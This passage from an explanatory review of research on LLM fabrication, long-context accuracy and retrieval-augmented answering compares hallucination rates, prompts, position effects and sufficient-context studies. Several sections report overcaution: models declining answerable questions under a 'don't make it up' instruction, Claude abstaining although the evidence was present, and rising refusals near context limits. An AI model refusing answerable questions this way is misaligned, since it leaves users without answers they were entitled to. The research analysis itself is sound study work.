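But the two models that collapsed belong to the same family, so the cause could also be something specific to how their developer built or trained them. Models with 128,000-token windows did not collapse on "128K" prompts. GLM 4.5's rate rose by 2 points, DeepSeek V3.1's by 1 and Llama 3.1 405B's by 4. These results are weaker evidence against the window limit as the cause if the prompts were shorter than labeled, and they may have been. The token totals in the first study imply that its "128K" prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, which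 would leave a quarter of the window empty. Its "200K" prompts did average about 200,000 tokens.

Roig suggests that Qwen3 Next may also have held up well because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. But Qwen3 235B has the same design, and its fabrication rate rose by 13 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens.

### Finding facts and inventing them

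A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still fabricate others. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.47% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18%, but the fabrication rate was 3.37% for GLM 4.5 Air and 49.50% for Llama 3.1 70B. A test limited to questions about facts in the documents would have made the two models look nearly equal.

Model size does not explain the difference well either. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more than the 8B version at 32,000 tokens, and the 405B version still had a fabrication rate of 26.51%. The GLM models mostly had low rates at that length, whatever their size. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training.

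*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, shows that a developer can teach a model to decline questions about things that don't exist without making it more reliable about things that do. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, declined to answer 87.1% of questions about made-up entities, up from 27.0% for its predecessor. On short questions about real entities, its hallucination rate barely changed, from 71.9% to 71.5%. These questions come without documents and test parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training.

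### Temperature

Roig compared four temperature settings across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. The fabrication rate was lowest at a temperature above zero in 48 combinations and at zero in 42. Roig concludes from this that a temperature of zero, which people often recommend for factual work, can increase hallucination for most models.

The comparison is uneven, however, because three of the four settings were above zero. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the cases (22 or 23). It had the lowest rate in 42, which suggests, if anything, a slight advantage for zero. The choice matters little in any case, because a model's overall accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures, and no setting brought GLM 4.6's fabrication rate below 69.53% at 200,000 tokens.

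A clearer drawback of setting the temperature to zero is that a model can get stuck repeating itself until it reaches the output limit. With 128,000 tokens of documents, this happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at a temperature of zero and 2% at 1.0. A higher temperature can break such a loop because it makes the choice of tokens more random.

### Commercial models at full capacity

Roig tested no proprietary models. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested three, plus DeepSeek V3.2, and count all four among the production models that businesses use. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels about two million tokens long, which they condensed to the length they needed. Each quiz had 30 questions, some about facts stated in the text, some about conclusions that follow from it, and some about information it does not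 contain. They filled 10% to 100% of each model's capacity, in steps of 10%, and placed the facts at ten depths in the text.

Faithfulness in this study is the percentage of questions about missing information that a model answered without inventing anything. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from the standard prompt and the second from a prompt that adds "Don't make it up".

| Model | Capacity in tokens | Faithfulness, all lengths | Faithfulness, at capacity | Stated facts found, at capacity |
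|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 86.5 / 87.0 | 86.0 / 86.0 | 99 / 97 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 74.1 / 89.8 | 73.0 / 90.0 | 89 / 72 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 175,000 | 83.2 / 82.4 | 78.0 / 77.0 | 68 / 67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 86.7 / 91.2 | 84.0 / 86.9 | 99 / 97 |

With the standard prompt, faithfulness at full capacity was within 3 points of the all-lengths average for three of the models and about 5 points below it for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each figure at capacity seems to be based on only about 100 answers, so a 5-point gap is about five answers. None of the four showed a surge in fabrication like GLM 4.6's, which is the most direct evidence that filling the context window does not have to cause one.

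However, the test could have missed a rise at shorter lengths. Gemini's shortest prompt was already 100,000 tokens long, so the results cannot show whether it fabricates less with a ten-page document. At capacity, the models invented answers to between 14% and 27% of the questions about missing information.

The standard prompt probably contributed to those rates. It instructed the models to give the most logical answer they could clearly infer from the story when the story did not state something explicitly. It did not mention the option of replying that the story contained no answer.

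### What "don't make it up" costs

The second prompt included that option, with instructions to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" where appropriate and not to make assumptions. It ended with "Don't make it up."

The change had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. DeepSeek V3.2's faithfulness rose by 4.5 points across all lengths, and it found only slightly fewer of the stated facts. ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness rose most, from 74.1% to 89.8%, but the share of stated facts it found fell from 96.4% to 90.3% on average, and from 89% to 72% at full capacity. Its score on questions that required a conclusion also fell at full capacity, from 88% to 68%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the losses to the model declining to answer even when the evidence was in the text.

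Suppose ChatGPT-5-mini, at full capacity, receives 100 questions of each kind. By these figures, the instruction prevents 17 inventions and costs 37 correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the instruction pays off only when an invention costs more than about 2.2 points. If just one question in ten lacked an answer, the break-even penalty would be nearly 10. (Both figures could be somewhat lower, because the instruction may also have turned some wrong answers to the other questions into abstentions.)

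The instruction may therefore be worth adding when searching court records, where an invented case could do serious damage, but less so for everyday questions about documents that usually contain the answer. Its drawbacks also depend on the length of the prompt, so a trial on short documents could understate them.

Faithfulness scores alone would not reveal any of these losses, because a model that declines every question scores 100%. Another part of the study spread the facts through the text instead of placing them together. In one of these tests, with most of the facts near the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini found none of the ten stated facts but still scored 100% for faithfulness, even with the standard prompt.

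Conversely, a model that normally abstains may invent an answer simply because the prompt demands one. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, gave seven models 5,750 transcripts of people reading stock sentences aloud and asked how much pain the speaker was in. The words contained no information about pain. Under cooperative prompting, six of the models declined to answer for nearly all of the transcripts. When forced to answer, most gave a score with low confidence, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated a confident score 53% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 76% of the time. Length played no part in these fabrications.

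### Newer models that decline instead

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, two open Qwen models, and two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. As in RIKER, a program generated a fictional world without using a language model. The world contained 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, and the longest version of the text ran to about 512,000 tokens. Across all the models and lengths, Eliav asked 5,760 times for facts that the text never stated and counted no fabrications.

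Refusals rose instead. The next table shows how often three of the models declined to answer when asked whether a false figure, such as the wrong width for a star, was right. The text contained the correct figure.

| Model | Window | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
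| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,000,000 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |

The count of zero fabricated answers means less at the longest inputs, because the test cannot distinguish a model that declines almost every question from one that has checked that the fact is missing. The result is more impressive at 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, where the models found nearly all the stated facts and still fabricated no answers.

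Eliav says the refusals rise as a model approaches its own "effective" ceiling. This is nearly circular, since the main sign of that ceiling is worse performance. The advertised window does not predict the refusals well. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have windows of the same size, but at 512,000 tokens one declined 79% of the time and the other 25%.

Newer models cannot fully explain why this result differs so much from Roig's, because the two Qwen models also fabricated nothing. The questions may have been easier to decline. In Eliav's world, all entities of the same type have the same set of attributes, so if a question asks for an attribute that the text never gives, there is probably no neighboring entry to copy it from. In RIKER, by contrast, a question about a pet deposit missing from one lease comes with other leases that do have one. If this is the explanation, many of the fabrications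 in Roig's studies are facts attached to the wrong person or document, and a longer prompt is riskier mainly because it contains more near matches.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* covers recent models, but it measures factual recall, not what models do with a long document that lacks the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on it, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

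### Errors toward the end of long answers

All of these tests require short answers. When a model writes a long answer, its own output fills more and more of the context. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, 2025) asked four small models to summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, requesting summaries of 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest documents. They split each summary into individual claims, scored how well the source supported each claim from 0 to 1, and compared the average scores for successive fifths of the summary.

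When Llama 3.1 8B summarized the longest documents, the first fifth of the summary scored 0.76 and the last fifth scored 0.61. Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to get worse toward the end, but Mistral 7B mostly did not. The decline was steeper in long summaries than in short ones. In short summaries, the drop was similar for sources of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

The method may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several passages could get a low score. However, scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered by the end.

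Yang and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause. As Llama's summaries grew, a larger share of its attention went to text it had already written, while Mistral's share stayed about level. This fits the theory that irrelevant text can draw attention away from the evidence, but it is a correlation, and the detailed comparison involves only two models. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) similarly reports that three models that describe images mentioned objects not in the picture more often later in their descriptions. The paper identifies context as a possible cause beyond length.

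The best remedy Yang and colleagues tried was to split the document into chunks, summarize each one separately and merge the results. This raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 and reduced its drop below the average of the rest from 10 points to 2. A method that adjusts the choice of each token to favor the source text improved most of the earlier parts but increased the final drop to about 16 points.

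## Experiments that separate length from search and distraction

In Roig's tests, a longer prompt meant more leases to search, more tenants with similar names and a different set of questions. Any of these could have raised the fabrication rate, and most comparisons of short and long inputs have the same problem. When the freezer owner's warranty passage is among 200,000 tokens of manuals, the model has to find it, similar passages can distract the model, the passage may be far from the question, and the whole input is longer. To learn which of these makes the output worse, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

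### Problems a model can recite but not solve

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out failed searches. They split four kinds of short problem into evidence and a question. In the simplest, the evidence listed the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them. The others were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming problems. They put the evidence in one piece at the very start of the prompt, which made it as easy as possible to find, and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham in between.

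In a separate run, the researchers told the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B perfectly copied 970 of 1,000 exam questions with 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, the same share as without them. Yet its accuracy on the exam questions fell 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. The 30 failed copies can explain at most 3 of those points, and only if the model answered all 30 questions correctly without the essays and incorrectly with them.

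The check is less conclusive for some other results. Mistral 7B copied only 68.5% of the exam questions when filler took up nearly all of its window of about 32,000 tokens, so failed retrieval could account for its entire loss of 20.3 points.

A more general limitation is that the check shows a model can copy the evidence when told to, but the accuracy runs did not include that instruction. The exam prompt asked only for the number of the correct option. Llama may have failed to use evidence that it could have recited, which is a narrower finding than the "perfect retrieval" in the title suggests.

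### Spaces instead of essays

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting by replacing the essays with spaces, which contain nothing a model could mistake for evidence. In another version, they moved the spaces to the start of the prompt, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other. Finally, they put the filler back in the middle and masked it, so the model's attention skipped it. The model then attended to the same tokens as in the short prompt, but the question came thousands of positions later. The table shows how Llama's accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

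| | Adding variables | School mathematics | Exam questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without filler | about 96% | about 87% | about 63% | about 57% |
| Essays between evidence and question | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Spaces before the evidence | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |

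On the variable-addition task, replacing essays with spaces recovered 37 of the 85 lost points. Moving the evidence next to the question recovered another 28, which left a loss of 20. Neither change helped much on the exam questions, where the loss stayed between 19 and 24 points. The effect of competing text and distance therefore depends heavily on the task.

The losses in the masked condition are the most surprising, because masked tokens receive no attention weight and attention dilution therefore cannot explain them. Du and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since it can leave a model better at handling some positions than others. However, a masked gap of 30,000 tokens never occurs in ordinary use, and the model had probably never encountered one. A run of 30,000 spaces is almost as unusual, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what happens with real documents.

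None of the conditions changes only length. Spaces still take up attention, and masking still leaves the gap. But the experiments show that accuracy can fall even when the filler contains nothing resembling the evidence. The exact figures are uncertain because the team ran each experiment only once. With masked filler, for example, Llama's accuracy on adding variables dropped by 35 points at 7,500 tokens, 24 at 15,000, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000.

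### A 67.6-point drop that may be refusals

The effect was much weaker in two of the three commercial models. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, OpenAI's GPT-4o still added every set of variables correctly. It lost 1.0 point on the exam questions, 3.1 on programming and 7.0 on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 also added every set correctly, lost less than 4 points on the exam questions and on programming, and gained 6.2 points on mathematics.

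Claude's accuracy on the exam questions, in contrast, fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. A loss of ability alone would not explain a score this low, because random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Claude probably often declined to answer or replied in a form that the scoring did not accept. It would have scored 14.6% if it had answered only about 18% of the questions at its usual accuracy. Du and colleagues mention that commercial models occasionally refused to recite evidence from long inputs, but the paper prints none of Claude's answers to the exam questions, so readers cannot use it to confirm this explanation.

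The same table of results almost certainly contains a copying error. At each of the four lengths, Claude's score for adding variables is identical to its score for programming, starting at 90.2%. That figure fits the programming test, where it would mean 148 of 164 problems, while all the other models' scores for adding variables are whole numbers. Claude's real results for adding variables are therefore probably missing. The paper also identifies the model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text but Claude 3.5 in the table.

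All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. The evidence that length does harm even without any distraction comes mainly from the two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

### Reciting the evidence first

If long prompts make it harder for a model to use evidence it can find, one remedy is to separate finding the evidence from using it. Du and colleagues first prompt the model to copy out the relevant passages, then give it a new, short prompt containing only those passages and the question.

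With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, reciting raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler, so a small part of the benefit was unrelated to length.

The team also tried the method with GPT-4o on two tasks from RULER. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes RULER as an extension of the basic needle test, with 13 tasks covering retrieval, tracing chains of facts, aggregation and question answering. The table shows accuracy at three of the six lengths tested.

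| | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one document, direct answer | 90.4% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Answer in one document, recite first | 92.2% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Answer across documents, direct answer | 71.2% | 68.4% | 63.2% |
| Answer across documents, recite first | 73.2% | 72.4% | 65.4% |

The largest gain was 4 points, at 32,000 tokens. But on questions that span several documents, GPT-4o lost 8.0 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens when it answered directly and 7.8 when it recited first. The method helped about as much at 4,000 tokens as at 128,000, so it did little to reduce the harm from length itself. This makes sense because the model still has to search the whole text when it recites, and it then answers without whatever it missed.

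Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because those models' retrieval failures made reciting less accurate than answering directly. For a model that retrieves well, reciting has an advantage that the accuracy figures do not measure, because a program can check that the recited passage occurs in the source before the model uses it. This check would catch an invented passage, but not a real passage that was the wrong one to use.

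### Harder searches and near matches

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma varied the difficulty of the search rather than removing it. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it benefits if readers conclude that prompts should be short, but it published the code for its experiments.

The basic design is a needle test, which hides a known fact (the needle) in a long text and asks the model about it. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", Chroma wrote eight needles, some worded much like the question and others less directly. Their average cosine similarity to the question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. In short texts, the stronger models found even the least similar needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. Since each needle and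 question stayed the same, the indirect wording became a problem only in combination with length.

Other needle tests make this harder to see. In one question from NoLiMa, a test that Chroma discusses, the model must name the character who has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A model can fail because it missed the sentence or because it does not know that the museum is in Helsinki. Almost three quarters of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge of this kind.

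Chroma then added distractors to an easy version of its own test. The needle said that the classmate's best advice was to write every week, while one distractor gave a college professor's best advice and another gave the classmate's *worst*. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The distractors did more damage in longer texts, so the effects of length and distraction do not simply add up. The results fit the theory that one close match can draw away more attention than thousands of irrelevant tokens.

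The order and type of irrelevant text also affect performance. When Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays, all 18 models did better on average than with the original order. Both versions contained the same sentences, so neither length nor the number of distractors explains the difference, and Chroma offers no firm explanation. If the result holds generally, tests that pad prompts with jumbled sentences will overstate how well a model handles a real report or novel. Chroma also cites a test in which a model tracks changes to a list in a computer program. Filler operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than filler that only prints text, although neither affects the correct answer.

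### The same question with 300 tokens or 113,000

Chroma's most practical comparison used 306 questions about long chat histories. One version of each prompt contained the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average. The other contained only the parts needed for the answer, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions, but a gap remained.

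This comparison is close to a choice people face between pasting in everything and selecting the relevant parts. It can't identify a cause, because the long version adds a search, irrelevant text and sometimes distractors together. It also measures the benefit of perfect selection, since Chroma built the short prompts from existing labels that marked the relevant passages and corrected them by hand. A real search system would sometimes miss a passage, so the gap between the two versions is an upper limit on what retrieval could gain from shortening the prompt in this way.

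Another of Chroma's tests required no search. The models had to reproduce a sequence of up to 10,000 repeated words, such as "apple", with one different word somewhere in it. All of them got worse as the sequence grew. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to copy 10,000 words that were nearly all "orange", its output included what looks like part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. The output grew along with the input in this test, so it measures the effect of output length as much as that of prompt length.

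### First, middle or last

Chroma placed its needles at 11 depths and found that position made no notable difference. This conflicts with one of the best-known findings about long prompts. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it is in the middle. Later studies have only sometimes reproduced that pattern.

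Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, think the studies disagree because they filled different shares of the window. *Lost in the Middle* and similar studies used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while a study that found no such effect used about 100,000. Veseli and colleagues tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. They placed the relevant text first, in the middle or last. If the accuracies for these positions are $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$, the strength of the effect is

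$$(a_F - a_M) + (a_L - a_M)$$

provided that both differences are positive, and zero otherwise. With made-up accuracies of 90%, 70% and 85%, for example, it would be 20 + 15 = 35 points.

The effect was strongest when the input filled up to half of the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for text at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for text at the end held up. When Llama 3 70B answered reasoning questions with a full window, accuracy was highest for text at the end, lower for the middle and lowest for the beginning.

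This is one of the few results suggesting that closeness to the window's limit matters, not just the number of tokens. A 6,000-token prompt fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but less than 5% of a 128,000-token one, so the same document could produce different position effects in different models. The evidence is limited because three of the six models belong to the Llama family and the main results are averages across models. The researchers suggest that the pattern comes from training mostly on short texts, but they did not test this.

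Each problem in the study came with two yes-or-no questions. Suppose the text states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. "Is Julie younger than Julian?" requires only retrieval, while "Is Samantha younger than Julian?" also requires reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B got 76% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 42% when it had not. On problems where retrieval succeeded, the dip in accuracy in the middle largely disappeared.

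Position effects therefore seem to arise mostly during the search. The losses Du and colleagues found remained even when models could recite the evidence, so they probably have a different cause. The two studies are compatible, because the models in the position study answered only 72% to 82% of the reasoning questions correctly even after successful retrieval, and guessing would score about 50%.

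Chroma's result is harder to reconcile, because Chroma tested models across their full context windows and still found no position effect. Its needle task may have been too simple, or the models it tested may have been better trained for long inputs. A cautious user could still put the most important passage at the end of the prompt, close to the question. This takes little effort, and it worked well at every length in the position study.

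### Lost answers and invented ones

In most of these experiments, the model's answer is only a number, a yes or no, or a program, so they measure accuracy and cannot detect fabrication. The needle tests come closer to detecting it because the model answers in its own words. But the text always contains the right answer, so these tests don't give the kind of fabrication rate that Roig measured.

In some of the errors, the model denies having information that it has, which is the opposite of fabrication. In an example from Du and colleagues, the prompt states that $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly works out that $x_2$ is 100. A few lines later, it states that it does not have the value of $x_2$ and declines to give $x_3$.

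Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar mistake when given a full chat history. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings, it replied that the history did not contain the dates, although the dates were there. Abstentions like this largely explain why the Claude models showed the widest gap between Chroma's short and long prompts.

The distractor test is the most relevant to fabrication. With four distractors, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer. GPT models had the highest rates and often gave confident wrong answers. Many of these answers repeated a distractor, as a model might copy "five years" from the freezer owner's outdated warranty.

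### What the newest models have improved

Developers' own reports show large gains on long inputs during 2026. Both OpenAI and Google use versions of a test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight. The test combines a search with distractors. OpenAI reports its models' best scores across reasoning settings. Google's figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google's version of the test may differ from OpenAI's, so scores are comparable only within each company.

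Anthropic uses GraphWalks, a test in which the model must trace links through a large network. Agentpedia reports F1 scores for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). F1 scores penalize both missing items and wrongly included ones.

| Model | Test | Score on shorter input | Score on longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, OpenAI | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
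| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, OpenAI | 100.0 (256,000–512,000) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MRCR, Google | 84.9 (128,000) | 26.3 (1 million) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MRCR, Google | 91.8 (128,000) | 54.0 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

The ability to find the right passage among similar ones has improved most. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 17.7 points between the two length ranges, while GPT-6 Astra lost only 3.7. Progress is uneven across developers. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score at a million tokens but reached only 54.0. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model, released in August, scored 97.0 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 81.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. The document gives no score at a million tokens, and Google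 has since released Gemini 4.

Models still seem to do worse on long inputs when a task draws on many parts of the text. On GraphWalks, Mythos 5 lost 11.7 points between 256,000 and a million tokens, and Opus 4.8 lost 17.8. But Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger network, so the task also gets harder and the loss is not due to length alone. On a simpler version of the task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

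These scores also show that a model's effective context length depends on the task and on how much loss is acceptable, so it cannot be a single number. If the minimum acceptable score on MRCR is 90, GPT-5.6 Sol's effective length is around 512,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's covers the entire tested range. If the maximum acceptable loss in Du and colleagues' essay condition is 10 points, Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128,000-token window, can handle school mathematics with 15,000 tokens of filler but not exam questions with even 7,500.

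Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces a model with a 4-million-token window and a score of 92.6% on RULER at that length. The same model scores 84.5% on AA-LCR and 68% on LongBench V2, which the company uses to measure reasoning across documents. A high RULER score therefore does not guarantee equally high scores on the other two tests. However, the three tests differ in both their questions and their length, so the lower scores do not establish a weakness in reasoning.

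Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with spaces, masking and position on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much those weaknesses have shrunk. The long-context scores don't show whether fabrication has fallen either, because the answer to every MRCR question is in the text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not break the results down by length.

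Newer tests are also beginning to check whether models can keep track of information that changes over the course of a long document. Ai2's *StateBench*, released in November 2026, tests this at four levels of difficulty. The freezer owner's two warranties are a simple example of this problem, since the model has to find both figures and work out which one still applies.

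## Experiments on retrieved documents

When a prompt is long, the model has to find the evidence itself, and its accuracy can fall as the prompt gets longer even when it finds the evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), separate software does the search. The freezer owner's model would then read a page of text instead of 200,000 tokens, but the page might come from the wrong warranty.

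### How a passage reaches the model

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a typical retrieval system to answer questions about the video game Minecraft. It works in five steps.

1. Software splits the 2,642 pages of a Minecraft wiki into 11,612 chunks of about 1,500 characters.
2. It indexes each chunk by its words and by an embedding, the vector that represents its meaning.
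3. When a question arrives, the software ranks the chunks by shared keywords and by similarity of vectors, and merges the two rankings.
4. It copies the top five chunks into the prompt, next to the question.
5. The model answers from the chunks, from its parametric knowledge or from both.

Some systems also reword the question before the search, or use a second model to reorder the results afterward, which is called reranking.

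The process can go wrong in several places. The collection may not contain the answer. Thakur and colleagues froze theirs at the end of March 2025, so it has nothing on copper horse armor, which the wiki did not cover until July. The search may miss a passage that exists, as it did for 9% of the questions whose answers were in the collection. The passage may be false or out of date, like the 2021 warranty. Or the model may misuse a good passage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures by four small models that had received the correct passage. In most of these failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

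### When a passage contains enough

To tell whether an error came from the search or from the model's reading of the results, researchers need to know whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if there is an answer $A'$ that is plausible given the information in $C$. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

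A company can apply this definition to live customer questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, a passage can be sufficient and false. For example, the 2021 warranty alone is sufficient context for the answer "five years".

Joren and colleagues work through three hard cases:

- Some questions need several linked facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to establish where Bob was born. It becomes enough if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
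- A question can be ambiguous. Someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This counts as sufficient because the text has the answer whichever Mia the person means.
- A passage can be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. A second sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

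Mia's case is debatable because a model that names only one sport is still guessing, as with the three bridges. Sufficient context therefore does not make every answer safe. Contradictory text counts as insufficient unless it contains a way to resolve the conflict. When the search returns both freezer warranties, the context is sufficient only if their dates show which one applies.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs, then tested whether a model could do the labeling. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only checked whether the context contained the known correct answer.

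A yes-or-no label also discards information. *CLADE* (2026) objects that it puts passages that narrow down the answer in the same category as passages that contribute nothing. A passage that ruled out one of the three bridges would improve the model's odds of answering correctly, but it would still be labeled "insufficient".

### What the models of 2024 did

The table shows how four models handled the 115 hand-labeled questions. The context was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

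| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

All four models made some errors even with sufficient context, so better retrieval alone would not have made them reliable. With insufficient context, each abstained on at least half the questions, but three still gave wrong answers to more than a third.

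Joren and colleagues also used three larger question sets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro labeling the contexts. When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. They had learned many of the answers in training. Other questions were yes-or-no, so a guess would be right half the time. In some cases the passage supplied one of the facts needed and the model had learned the rest. The main argument against having a system refuse whenever the context is insufficient is that it would lose all of these correct answers.

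In the study's best-known result, models abstained less often when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text makes a model more confident.

Gemini's fall is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its 100% abstention rate comes from FreshQA, a set of 452 questions whose answers change over time, so abstaining without a source is sensible. For the second run, the researchers supplied web pages that people had picked to support the answers, and 77.4% of the questions then had sufficient context. A model that answered only those questions would abstain on 22.6%, close to Gemini's rate. Claude's 52% is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which implies that Claude answered between about 51% and 64% of the questions correctly on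 each of the three sets.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary for the general public, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure covers the whole question set, while the second covers only the questions whose passages were insufficient, which are probably harder. Gemma did have a serious problem, but the comparison exaggerates how much of it the passages caused.

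### Search off and search on

Two studies from 2026 ran newer models on the same questions with and without retrieval, and included questions that had no answer. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft. They took the unanswerable questions from wiki pages created after the collection's cutoff, and checked for signs that the models had learned those pages in training. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 general questions and let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. About half of these questions were unanswerable because they were about the future, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

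| Question set | Measure | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, 700 answerable | Correct answers | 24.3% | 68.5% |
| Minecraft, 300 unanswerable | Correct abstentions | 17.1% | 56.4% |
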